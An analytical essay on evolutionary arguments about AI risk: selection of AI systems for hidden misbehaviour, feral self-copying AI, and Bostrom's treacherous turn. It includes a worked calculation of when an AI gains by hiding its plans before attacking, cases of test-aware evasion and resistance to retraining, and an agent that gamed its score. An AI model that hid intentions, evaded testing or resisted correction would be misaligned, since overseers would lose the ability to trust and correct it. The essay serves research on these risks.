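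This reply seems logically right. We cannot infer anything about whether AI will be selfish from Lewontin's conditions alone. But Hendrycks could answer that developers are under so much competitive pressure that they do not really choose what they breed. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition. Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of lawsuits over the 1988 bombing of its flight over Lockerbie, which exposed serious lapses in its security.

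The aviation comparison works for AI failures that resemble plane crashes. A crash is public, investigators look for the cause, and the airline loses money. Customers can select only against faults they notice and dislike. If an AI system flatters its user or conceals an error, the user may never find out and may even prefer it to a more honest rival. Hendrycks lists seeming useful, as distinct from being useful, among the traits that could spread.

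Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that modern AI systems are opaque even to their makers. They reply that breeders have always worked without fully understanding what they bred. Potato breeders knew nothing about genes, and their crops sometimes turned poisonous, but this did not make their selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. This reply is only partly reassuring, because a breeder's foresight covers only the traits that the breeder can see or predict, and other traits change as by-products. Suppose hiding mistakes makes a model score better, and developers keep the high scorers without detecting the habit. The habit will then spread under human control much as it would under natural selection. Opacity stops developers from correcting such a link between success and bad behaviour, although it does not create the link.

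Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, the systems would have "gone feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and breed on their own. Over many generations, the two would then expect much of what Hendrycks predicts, including systems that resist being switched off. They cannot rule out that someone will release such systems by accident or set up a ruthless contest among AI systems on purpose.

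### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans decide which systems get copied, from ecosystem scenarios, in which success in an open environment decides it. This closely matches the distinction between domesticated and feral systems. The researchers warn that in ecosystem scenarios selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

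One example is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites of the parasites, without a human choosing which programs to keep. This is good evidence that selfish behaviour can arise without foresight. However, Tierra ran in a sealed environment, so it is poor evidence about how easily such programs would spread outside one.

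Both sides agree that blind evolution of AI in the wild would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is. Müller and colleagues think some current techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, above all the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry objects that humans chose the tests, which are standard sets of programming problems, and that an agent's score largely determines whether it has offspring. He is right that this is breeding, but the variation isn't blind either, since a language model proposes the modifications. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore combines human judgement about what counts as success with machine judgement about how to achieve it, whereas the labels "breeder" and "ecosystem" describe only who does the selecting.

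Müller and colleagues also object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weights model, one whose developer has published its learned parameters. Even if the developer selects for docility, a social media platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at attacking computers. Boudry answers that breeding does not require central control, since countless farmers produced the crops of the Middle Ages without it. He argues that variety among breeders should make it less likely that all AI systems end up selfish. He adds that the platform and the criminal are pursuing human purposes, just as tobacco companies did when they made cigarettes addictive.

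That answer keeps the definition of domestication but makes it much less reassuring. Tobacco companies planned carefully, and their products still killed their customers. In a contest between AI and humanity, a developer's foresight counts as humanity's only to the extent that the developer uses it to protect people in general. A firm that plans only to sell more copies of its AI is helping AI in that contest, whatever the firm intends.

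The biologists and Boudry disagree about whether breeding AI for intelligence makes it harder to control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises the biologists' case. Farmers breed animals for traits that leave human control intact, and thousands of years of breeding have made animals easier to manage. AI developers, however, are breeding for cognitive ability, the trait that allows humans to stay in control. Boudry replies that people have bred chess programs for cognitive ability for decades, and that programs far stronger than any grandmaster are no harder to control.

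Chess programs show that ability does not bring a wish to escape. But they are an easy case, because they model positions on a board, not the people who run them. Selection for skill at office work or negotiation favours systems that understand people, including people who might want to switch them off. So Müller and colleagues are probably right that this kind of breeding increases the ability to evade control, and Boudry is right that the motive to do so has to come from somewhere else.

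### Does control breed resistance?

Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control selects for whatever can escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that of 1,000 variants of a system, 900 obey, 90 disobey openly, and 10 disobey only in situations that the developer rarely tests. Testing removes 95% of the open offenders but only 5% of the hidden ones. The number of offenders falls from 100 to about 14, but the share that are hidden rises from 10% to 68%.

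Whether the hidden ones then spread depends on how large their advantage is. If they leave 11 successors for every 10 that an obedient system leaves, and testing removes 5% of them in each generation, their number relative to obedient systems grows by a factor of 1.1 × 0.95, or about 1.045, per generation. In general, a trait with a reproductive advantage of R stops gaining once testing removes 1 − 1/R of its carriers in each generation. For R = 1.1 that is about 9%, which a competent developer might well achieve.

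According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's release, human control over AI reproduction has to be "absolute and complete". This seems too strong for breeding, because if an unwanted trait gives systems only a modest advantage, a developer can hold it back by catching a modest share of the systems that have it. The claim is closer to the truth for feral systems. If an escaped program makes 10 working copies of itself per generation, defenders have to remove more than 90% of them just to stop their number from growing, and the survivors will tend to be the hardest to find.

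Boudry accepts that feral AI would be very hard to eliminate, and thinks somebody will probably release it one day. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. A reader of his post added that feral AI would not be wild, because feral dogs keep many traits that people bred into their ancestors. That point seems fair for the first generations after an escape but weaker for later ones, since selection would have had time to remove any docility that hindered reproduction.

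Boudry also observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a parasite's dependence on its host protects the host only while the parasite has no alternative, and feral AI might eventually stop needing human-run power stations and data centres.

An ecosystem scenario might not involve blind selection for long. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, discussing the PNAS paper, explains that a language model could predict what it needs to copy itself and survive, then look for code that meets those needs. A bacterium, by contrast, has to wait for a useful gene to come along. Boudry and Friederich likewise expect advanced AI, once outside human control, to direct its own development by explicit criteria. So the two camps largely agree that the most advanced feral systems would plan. Base rates from rats and weeds would therefore understate what these systems could do.

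### What a breeder can miss

The exchange continued in July 2026, when PNAS published a letter from Boudry arguing that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour (their "phenotype"). Behavioural tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

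Testing can miss a rare failure that will occur many times in use. Suppose a system fails badly, at random, once in every 100,000 uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99999^10,000) of seeing even one failure, and would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance. If customers then use the system ten million times, they should expect about 100 failures.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders could select only on phenotypes until genetic engineering arrived. He grants that breeding AI in this way carries some risk, but sees nothing new in it. He is right about the history, but the comparison leaves out how much harm a single fault can do. A dog with a hidden bad temper can bite only the people near it. Millions of people may use copies of the same AI model, all with the same hidden fault, and some of those copies may have access to bank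 accounts or factories. A failure rate that is acceptable in dogs could therefore be unacceptable in such a system.

Random faults are also the easier kind, because more testing will eventually find them. But if a system can tell when it is being tested and misbehaves only at other times, the chance of a failure in each test is zero, and running 300,000 tests would reveal no more than running ten. Dogs have never been able to evade selection this way because they don't know what the breeder is looking for. This problem comes from the system's own foresight, and the long history of breeding animals without understanding their genes offers no guidance on it.

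The rest of the exchange is about what to do under uncertainty, which has less bearing on what shapes AI and none on how likely displacement is. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that when some experts fear the collapse of society, governments should act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that precaution has downsides too, and cites opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the burning of fossil fuels.

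Their evidence about copying is more relevant. They cite two papers, from 2025 and 2026, reporting that AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting and had made unauthorised copies on other machines. They add that this ability did not come from evolution. But it does mean that people's control over AI reproduction now depends on safeguards rather than on the systems' inability to reproduce.

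### Whose foresight?

In this debate, "directed by intelligence" can refer to foresight on the human side of the contest or on the AI side. A developer may predict that a cautious model will sell better, and train it to be cautious. An AI system may predict that an inspector will reject it if it admits to a fault, and conceal the fault. Selection can also happen without any foresight, as when a program in Tierra leaves more copies because it happens to be shorter.

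Who controls copying and whether the system plans are separate questions, so four combinations are possible:

| | The AI system does not plan | The AI system plans |
|---|---|---|
| People decide which systems get copied | A chess program | An AI agent that negotiates on behalf of a firm |
| Success in an open environment decides | A computer virus that mutates as it spreads | An escaped agent that chooses where to copy itself |

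People can plan in all four, so the left-hand column is the pairing in which only the incumbent plans, and the right-hand column is the one in which both sides do. The exception is a change that nobody notices, such as a slow growth in dependence on a system that is awkward to replace. If the system isn't planning in such a case, neither side is, and the invasion record applies most directly. The pairing therefore depends on a system's column, while whether it is domesticated or feral determines only its row.

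Ordinary breeding can easily produce a planner. Suppose a firm wants an agent to negotiate with its suppliers. It tries 20 versions and keeps the ones that get the lowest prices. The best versions will probably predict what a supplier will accept or refuse, and which facts would weaken the agent's position. After several rounds, the firm has an agent that reasons strategically. The firm directed every round and never lost control of copying, so the agent is thoroughly domesticated. But its ability to predict suppliers may well carry over to predicting the firm's own managers.

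The agent would still need a reason to work against those managers. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system that understood its situation would try to subvert its domestication by pretending to be docile. But they object that this explanation is nearly circular, because the system must already be selfish to have a motive to pretend.

But a goal that conflicts with the developer's plans would be enough. Suppose the negotiating agent has ended up pursuing low prices for their own sake, and the firm decides to retrain it to value good relations with suppliers. If the agent predicted the retraining and the higher prices that would result, it would have a reason to hide how single-minded it was, even with no interest in survival or reproduction as such. This is the argument from instrumental convergence, according to which many different goals give a system the same reasons to preserve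 itself and gain power. Boudry and Friederich have a good answer to the argument from selfish selection, but they expressly leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper, and they say that their case does not rule out catastrophes from AI deception that involve no gradual evolution of selfishness.

Boudry has since tried to answer that argument separately. In *What Does AI Want?* he distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are lasting drives tied to a sense of self, from the "goals" of software, which are narrow targets that depend on context. In his view, a language model wants nothing and will wait forever if nobody asks it a question. He argues that when a model appears to deceive, it is imitating the deceptive people in its training text. Real deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, and a deployed model gains nothing of that kind.

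This is partly right. A system without lasting goals is unlikely to spend years preparing to displace anyone, and we shouldn't assume that AI has an animal's drive for dominance. But foresight, as defined here, doesn't require an evolved drive. A system that withholds a fact because it predicts that the truth would spoil a negotiation is deceiving strategically, even if its goal lasts only until the negotiation ends. A human prompt may start the process without determining the steps that follow. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of their skills attacked the company Hugging Face.

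Boudry's biological definition also excludes too much. During training, developers reinforce the answers that human raters approve of. If raters sometimes approve of false but convincing answers, the system's habit of giving them will grow stronger. The system needs no motive for this, just as a moth needs none for the false eyes on its wings. Better-informed raters can correct such a habit, but a system that predicts what raters know may adjust its answers as they learn. Anyone who finds a system misleading people therefore needs to find out which of the two is the cause, because the remedies differ.

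### Questions for placing a particular system

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can measure it. They propose checking each AI system for five properties: whether it can copy itself or start new instances; whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist; whether these can vary; whether rewards, markets or evasion select among the variants; and whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or the like. Developers of high-impact systems would have to record each system's ancestry and could not release one that acquires cloud computing or deploys itself without supervision.

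These are sensible questions about evolution, though Rana and Singh give no numbers for the release thresholds they propose. An AI agent that remembers past work, writes its own tools and uses a browser already has several of the five properties, so the ability to copy itself without permission probably matters most. The larger gap is that none of the five concerns planning. Rana and Singh want the safety question to be whether a system can become a lineage, but a single system that never reproduced could still deceive its operators. The tests they propose for whether a system accepts being shut down would help if the system did not recognise them as tests.

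A reader who wants to place a particular system could ask:

1. Who decides which versions get copied, and could the system copy itself without their consent?
2. Could a harmful trait help a version do well by the standards those people use?
3. Would they notice such a trait, and would they suffer if they missed it?
4. Do changes that the system makes to its own code, memory or tools carry over to later versions?
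5. Does the system choose what to do by predicting how people will react?
6. Does it have a goal that conflicts with what people want, and does the goal last long enough to matter?

The answers to the first four questions show how far a system has moved from breeding towards an ecosystem. The fifth determines the pairing. The sixth is separate, because a system can plan well and still be entirely on its users' side.

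With a chess program, only the humans plan, because people decide which versions to keep and the program predicts only moves on a board. The Darwin Gödel Machine differs on question 4, since its agents pass their modifications on. But it belongs in the same pairing as the chess program, because those modifications are attempts to write better code, not to influence people. The negotiating agent counts as thoroughly domesticated under question 1 and as a planner under question 5. If its goal also conflicts with the firm's, the two are in a contest in which both sides plan, even though the firm bred the agent.

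Question 5 is the hardest to answer from outside, because a system can produce the same sentence from habit or from prediction. One useful test is to change what the people in a situation know and see whether the system changes its behaviour to match, including in situations unlike any in its training. The answer may also change between versions, since developers who want agents to finish longer jobs have a commercial reason to breed for planning.

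## Estimating what planning adds for the challenger

A weed population exposed to a new herbicide survives only if some of its plants are already resistant. A challenger that plans can adapt faster than the weed because it doesn't have to wait for a lucky variant to multiply. It can also use strategies that selection would rarely produce, such as accepting a loss now to win later. These two advantages need separate estimates, since a challenger may learn quickly without having a long-term strategy, or the reverse.

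### How fast a population recovers from a change

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how quickly a population recovers when its environment changes. Each member chooses between two actions, a and b. In any generation only one action succeeds, and it is the same for every member. Members that chose it have offspring and the rest have none. A plant might face such a choice if its seeds could sprout early or late, and each year brought either a frost that killed all the early seedlings or a drought that killed all the late ones.

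Let p be the chance that a succeeds, and let f be the chance that a member of a given lineage chooses a. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. If all its members always chose the likelier action, the whole lineage would die out the first time the other one succeeded. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong f its "growth regret":

R = p ln(p / f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

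With p at 0.60 and f at 0.40, R is about 0.081, so the lineage typically grows about 8% less per generation than it could. Near the best value, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so cutting regret to 1% of its starting value requires cutting the error to about a tenth.

In their worked case, p shifts permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. Nearly everyone still has an f of 0.40, which used to be the best value, but 1 member in 10,000 already has an f of 0.60. Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which the population could recover:

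- Darwinian: nobody's behaviour changes. The adapted members leave more offspring on average, so their share grows.
- Lamarckian: the other members also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap, so f′ = f + λ(0.60 − f). In the worked case λ is 0.1.
- Agent-directed: before learning, the other members try out n variants of their behaviour. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ, and an outside evaluator picks the best. The remaining gap is then (1 − λ)(1 − ρU) times the old one, where U is the highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. In the worked case n is 1 and ρ is 0.5.

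Selection continues in all three. The table gives the long-run rate at which regret shrinks and the average time, across 200,000 simulations, for it to fall to 1%.

| | Formula for the rate | Rate in the worked case | Generations to cut regret to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.162 | about 145 |
| Lamarckian | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.824 | 6.2 |

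Here Δ is the growth advantage of the adapted members. It equals the initial regret of the others, which is 0.081. G measures what search adds, and is the average of −ln(1 − ρU), about 0.307.

A rough calculation gives similar times. The average error has to fall from 0.20 to 0.02, a tenth of its starting value. Learning alone leaves 90% of the error each generation, so this takes about 22 generations (0.9^22 ≈ 0.1). With search, an average variant closes a quarter of the gap before learning starts, so about 67.5% of the error remains each generation (0.75 × 0.9), and the same fall takes about six generations (0.675^6 ≈ 0.09). Under Darwinian adaptation, the error falls only as the adapted members replace the others, so their share has to climb from 0.01% to about 90%.

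Most of the 145 generations pass while the adapted type is still rare. Its ratio to the rest of the population grows by about 8% per generation, so it needs about 114 generations to reach half, but only 27 more to reach 90%. Lo and Zhao call this delay the "seed penalty". Each tenfold reduction in the starting share adds about 28 generations. If nobody starts with the right behaviour, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation. Learning and search avoid the penalty because they improve everybody's behaviour at once.

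The difference between 145 and 22 generations is therefore due more to how rare the right behaviour was at the start than to learning. If a tenth of the population had started with it, Darwinian adaptation would have taken about 55 generations. Slow learning can even be worse than none. With λ at 0.01, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations, because individuals without the right behaviour improve just enough to weaken selection against them. More search has diminishing returns. Five variants per generation cut the agent-directed time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, but twenty cut it only to about 3.7, since no variant can close more than half the gap.

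All these times depend on the evaluator knowing which behaviour is best. When Lo and Zhao give the evaluator the wrong target, the lineage approaches that target as fast as it would the right one, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. If the evaluator prefers 0.30 when the best value is 0.60, a lineage that starts at 0.40 will score steadily better while its true regret more than doubles, from 0.081 to 0.192. Something similar happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system that rewrites its own coding agents. One of its agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed when it had made up its use of tools.

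Selection can correct a wrong target if some members still behave correctly, but it corrects small errors more slowly than large ones. Correctly behaving members, at 0.60, would need about 50 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population against a lineage stuck at 0.30, and about 400 against one stuck at 0.70.

### From a changed environment to a contest

Lo and Zhao model adaptation to a changed environment in which no opponent fights back. They also assume that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator makes no random mistakes. Applying the model to a challenger is therefore an inference, which assumes that each defence by the incumbent changes the challenger's environment.

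Suppose the incumbent changes its defences every 50 generations. In that time, the adapted type in a Darwinian challenger would grow from 0.01% to about 0.6%, and then a different rare type would have to start growing. An agent-directed challenger would be almost fully adapted for more than 40 of the 50 generations. Its generations may also be much shorter. Running variants in parallel adds no time to a generation, and Lo and Zhao cite roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked in parallel on a famous fluid-flow problem and, according to OpenAI, reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours.

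The ratio of 145 to 6.2, about 23, compares times, so it does not measure how much more likely planning makes displacement. It also depends on parameter values that Lo and Zhao chose for illustration. Speed changes the result only if the incumbent could have stopped a slower challenger. A challenger that nobody resists will win even if it is slow, and some defences may stop even a fast one.

Much of the speed gain doesn't come from foresight either. The agent in the model makes variants, and an evaluator identifies the best one. The agent's only forward-looking decision is how many variants to try. A developer who tests thousands of versions of a chess program gives the program much the same advantage, although the program plans nothing outside the game. An estimate that already accounts for the pace of AI development would therefore double-count much of this gain if it added the whole gain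 again for planning. Foresight would let a challenger predict a defence and prepare for it before it exists, but the model omits this advantage because its agent always responds after the change.

### Strategies that selection cannot assemble

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the social theorist Jon Elster argues that planners can reach results that natural selection has no general way of reaching. He pictures a population as a machine that receives random mutations. A mutation spreads if it raises reproductive success and otherwise disappears. Each mutation that spreads changes which later ones would help. The process stops when no available mutation would be an improvement. Elster calls this point a local maximum, because a much better design may exist that no series of small improvements leads to.

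A useful mutation is also no more likely to occur because a population needs it. Elster compares mutations to misprints. Breaking a typesetter's glasses will produce more misprints in the second edition of a book, but it won't make those misprints any more likely to correct factual errors in the first.

He concludes that selection lacks two abilities that planners have:

- Waiting means turning down an improvement in order to take a better one later. Suppose that carriers of form A of a protein leave 10 offspring, carriers of B leave 11 and carriers of C leave 15. A can mutate into B or C, but B can't mutate into C. If B happens to arise first, it will spread, and C will be out of reach.
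- An indirect strategy means accepting a change for the worse because it leads to something better. Suppose instead that carriers of B leave only 8 offspring, and that A can reach C only through B. B will normally die out before C arises.

People do both. An investor consumes less today to consume more later. A government that grants patents slows the spread of existing inventions so that inventors have a reason to produce new ones.

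Elster accepts that selection can find the best design by luck. When the environment changes, an organ that evolved for one use may turn out to suit another, and the population may then reach a design it could not have reached before. Selection might also find an indirect route in a large population, if one of the few carriers of B mutates into C before B disappears. So it is safer to say that selection rarely finds indirect routes than that it never does.

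His view of planners seems too generous. He presumes they will reach the best result and thinks only their failures need a special explanation. But people who plan far ahead often fail, and Midgley's leaded petrol is just one famous example. Planners can attempt strategies that selection would almost never try, but they won't necessarily succeed.

Elster also holds that natural selection produced the human ability to plan through its usual small improvements. A process that works without looking ahead can therefore produce agents that plan. Similarly, repeated selection for low prices could produce a negotiating agent that plans.

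### Hiding strength until it can win

A challenger that hides its strength is waiting in something close to Elster's sense, because it forgoes what it could take now. It may also be following an indirect strategy if it helps its opponent in the meantime. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls the AI version of this the "treacherous turn". In this scenario, a weak AI cooperates, and does so better as it becomes more intelligent. Once it is strong enough, it turns on people without warning and starts to reshape the world according to its own goals.

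The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* explains why an AI might change its behaviour once it is strong enough to take what it wants and resist its operators. Until then, it gets more from trade than from force, and its operators can shut it down or change its goals.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI system values control at 100 and defeat at 0. If it acts today, it has a 10% chance of winning, so acting now is worth 10. If it cooperates for ten years first, its chance of winning rises to 90%, but each year there is a 5% chance that people discover its plan and shut it down. Its chance of remaining undiscovered for all ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so waiting is worth about 0.60 × 90 = 54. Waiting is the better choice as long as the yearly chance of discovery is below about 20%.

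This estimate depends mainly on two assumptions, that the AI becomes stronger relative to people and that its intentions stay hidden. If human defences improved as fast as the AI did, its chance of winning would stay at 10% and it would gain nothing by waiting.

Blind selection does badly with the same opportunity. Suppose a variant holds back now and so leaves 9 copies for every 10 that its greedier rivals leave. After 50 generations, its numbers relative to theirs will have fallen to about 0.5% of what they were, and it will probably be gone before its restraint can bring any benefit. If cooperation instead brings an advantage from the start, as it does for an AI system that customers like, cooperative variants will spread. But selection won't favor the ones that would later turn on people over the ones that wouldn't, so a disposition to turn would survive only by accident or as a by-product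 of something useful.

Evolved animals sometimes wait until they are stronger before they fight. A young stag, for example, avoids fights with larger males until it has grown. Selection shaped this behavior over many generations, because stags that fought too early left fewer young. No AI system descends from systems that overpowered humanity at the right moment, so a system would have to work out the timing for itself or be very lucky to time such a move well.

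Bostrom warns against imagining only one form of the strategy. An AI that expected its makers to give the next system similar goals might not care about its own survival. It might then malfunction in a way that reassured the engineers who examined it, so that they trusted its successor more. This strategy is very indirect, because the system that carries it out doesn't survive to benefit.

In another of his cases, the AI's goal is to make a project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do so is to be helpful. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it conceals this idea until nobody can stop it. An early test for hidden intentions could not have caught this system, because it had none yet.

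If Bostrom is right, we can learn little about strong AI systems from the good behaviour of weak ones. In his story, accidents become rarer as AI becomes more intelligent, and people reasonably infer that more intelligent AI is safer. But all their evidence comes from before the turn, so it would be misleading in the same way as a base rate from the wrong reference class.

A sceptic could object that this reasoning makes the theory impossible to refute, since it counts both good and bad behaviour as consistent with a hidden threat. The objection has some force, but good behaviour is still evidence against scheming unless a schemer would never give itself away. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system is scheming, and that a schemer would give itself away in 30% of test programmes. If the system passes, the chance falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.90), or about 7%. If a schemer never gave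 itself away, the chance would stay at 10%. We should therefore learn most from testing systems that are intelligent enough to try deception but not yet good at it, which is why the behaviour of AI systems in 2025 and 2026 is useful evidence.

### Evolved deception and planned deception

One could object that foresight may add little to a challenger's ability to deceive, because evolution produces excellent deceivers without it. Harmless hoverflies look like wasps. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, which raise the chicks, and the eggs often have markings that match the host's own.

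But selection refined these tricks over an enormous number of trials. When a host throws out an egg that looks wrong, the cuckoo that laid it loses one chick, while cuckoos with better-matched eggs continue to breed. These losses do little harm to the population and improve the match over generations, without any cuckoo needing to know what the host sees or believes.

A challenger that wants to overpower an incumbent may get only one attempt, because failure will expose it. Suppose that a trick works 60% of the time. If cuckoos lay 1,000 eggs, 600 chicks survive, and the next generation will probably do better. A system that has only one chance to deceive its overseers has a 40% chance of ruin and nothing to pass on. Selection would be a poor way to develop such a trick. A planner can at least prepare by predicting what the overseers will check and what they will believe.

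Planned deception is also more flexible. If hosts start to recognise foreign eggs by their size, cuckoos can adapt only over generations, as those whose eggs match better leave more young. A person who notices that a lie isn't working can change it during the conversation.

The contrast is less sharp for AI, since training can reinforce convincing falsehoods over millions of conversations, far more practice than any human liar gets. Only the last step, using that skill against people trying to keep control, might have to work the first time. AI could therefore combine the cuckoo's long practice with a planner's ability to use a skill in a new situation, which seems more dangerous than either alone.

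### Can selection learn to anticipate?

A deeper objection comes from research on evolvability, the capacity of a population to produce useful new variation. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue that evolution and learning are formally linked. Learning systems use past experience to deal with new cases, and nobody thinks this requires them to see the future. In the University of Southampton's announcement of the paper, Watson says natural selection is "sufficient to produce significant features of intelligent problem-solving". If so, Elster may have drawn the line between selection and planning in the wrong place.

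Watson, Mills and colleagues had set out the difficulty a year earlier, in *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015). They asked whether evolution can prepare organisms for environments they have never met, and noted that the conventional answer is no. They added that selection does nothing new if it merely finds designs that worked well across past environments. A challenge to the conventional answer therefore has to show success in unfamiliar conditions.

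*Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) reports computer simulations in which logic circuits and models of folded RNA molecules evolved toward goals that kept changing. Each new goal combined the same subgoals in a different way. The simulated organisms became able to adapt quickly to combinations they had never encountered.

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) examined when this works by simulating networks of genes that produced insect-like body patterns, with features such as wings and antennae present or absent. The full family had eight patterns, but selection favoured only three of them. Under some conditions the networks still became prone to produce other members of the family. It helped if the environment was noisy, or if selection penalised connections between genes, which kept the networks simple. If the environment changed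 too quickly or too slowly, the networks did not capture what the patterns had in common. Networks could also memorise the three patterns at the expense of producing new ones.

Living bacteria provide stronger evidence. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey required lineages of a common bacterium to mutate back and forth between a form that makes cellulose and one that doesn't. Whenever a lineage failed to switch in time, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a successful one. One of four populations evolved a short stretch of DNA that mutated about 10,000 times as often as before, and these mutations could turn cellulose production on and off. Lineages that switched this way died out in about 10% of transitions, compared with 26% earlier. In the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), Rainey calls this "what appears to be 'foresight'".

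It took a great deal of repetition and death, though. The successful population went through 80 switches over 720 days. Another population died out. Barnett and his co-authors replaced failed lineages, and they calculate that all four populations would otherwise have died out early. They call their procedure contrived, but think disease-causing bacteria face similar conditions inside a host. The bacteria in the experiment also prepared for only one change, which had already happened to their ancestors dozens of times.

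This research shows that selection can do some of what foresight does, but not all of it. Selection can prepare a population for recurring challenges and for new combinations of familiar parts. But it needs many earlier cases of the same kind, and humanity has never been displaced, so AI has no such cases to learn from.

But parts of such a displacement, including persuading people, finding weaknesses in software and earning money, come up repeatedly when developers train and use AI. Selection could make a system good at each of these even if the system doesn't plan, and the simulations by Parter and colleagues suggest that skill with the parts can help with unfamiliar combinations. An AI system that doesn't plan could therefore be better prepared for a contest with people than Elster's argument implies. It would still be unlikely to carry out a long sequence of actions whose early steps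 left it worse off, unless its training had rewarded such sequences.

### What limits the advantage

Planning doesn't give a challenger a motive to displace anyone, so Bostrom's argument also requires goals that conflict with human ones, and how likely such goals are needs separate evidence. Suppose that a challenger that doesn't plan has a 5% chance of displacing the incumbent, and that planning triples this to 15%, but only if the challenger's goals conflict with the incumbent's. If one planner in five has such goals, the average chance for planners is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7%, which is only 40% higher than the chance for challengers that don't plan.

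The 5% for harmless planners is also uncertain. It could be too high, because a planner that wants to help people may notice that it is displacing them and stop. It could be too low if people hand over more decisions to a planner because it is helpful.

A plan against an opponent is also only as good as the planner's model of that opponent. The AI in Bostrom's story has to judge how strong it is, what people will notice and how they will react to an attack unlike any they have seen. If a plan has ten steps that must all work, and each has a 95% chance, the plan has a 60% chance of success. If a worse model of people lowers each chance to 80%, the plan's chance falls to 11%. These figures are too pessimistic for mistakes that people don't notice, because the planner can revise its plan after a failed step, but they are closer to the truth for mistakes that reveal what it is doing.

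AI systems have an unusual advantage here. They learn from a vast amount of human writing and talk to people all day, so they can probably predict ordinary human behaviour quite well. They would find it much harder to learn from existing records how governments and companies would behave during an attempted takeover, and they could hardly rehearse one on real people without warning them.

Planning can also lead a challenger to avoid conflict. Unlike a rat that eats the last clutch of eggs on an island, a planner can compare what it would gain by fighting with what it would lose, including the risk of defeat and the value of what the incumbent provides. It may then prefer to bargain or to leave the incumbent alone. In the ten-year example, the system chooses only between attacking now and attacking later. If it could also cooperate indefinitely, and valued the result at 60, it would never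 attack, because waiting to attack is worth only 54.

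## Estimating what planning adds for the incumbent

People have long fought rats, weeds and viruses, none of which can plan, and this history is fairly direct evidence of what planning adds for an incumbent. People usually win when the challenger occupies a small area and one team is in charge. They do much worse when the challenger has spread widely, or when success depends on millions of people sharing the burden.

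### Clearing invaders from islands

The largest record of such campaigns covers attempts to rid islands of invasive animals. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) lists 1,550 attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. The incumbents were mostly native animals and plants, and people planned on their behalf. More than half of the attempts targeted rats, usually with poison. There were 1,081 successes and 146 failures, a success rate of 88% among those 1,227 attempts.

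That rate leaves out 167 attempts in which people removed the invader but it later returned. Leaving them out makes sense when testing the methods, because a rat that arrives by boat the next year does not show that the poison failed. But the native birds had only a few years without the invader. If the 167 count as failures, the success rate falls to 1,081 / 1,394, or 78%. For rats, which account for 135 of the returns, it falls from 88% to 72%. Spatz and colleagues add that people under-report failures, so the true rates are probably lower.

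Most of the targets were also small. The median island cleared of rats covered about 10 hectares, or roughly 14 football pitches. The success rate was 82% on inhabited islands but seems to have been close to zero on continents. In an older study, *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, Bomford and O'Brien reported that nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced pest from any continent, despite numerous attempts.

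Weed eradication also succeeds less often as the infested area grows. In 2002 the ecologists Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn surveyed attempts to eradicate agricultural weeds and found that people could usually eradicate infestations smaller than one hectare. Between one and 1,000 hectares, a quarter to a third of attempts succeeded. Costs rose so quickly with area that Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success unlikely above 1,000 hectares.

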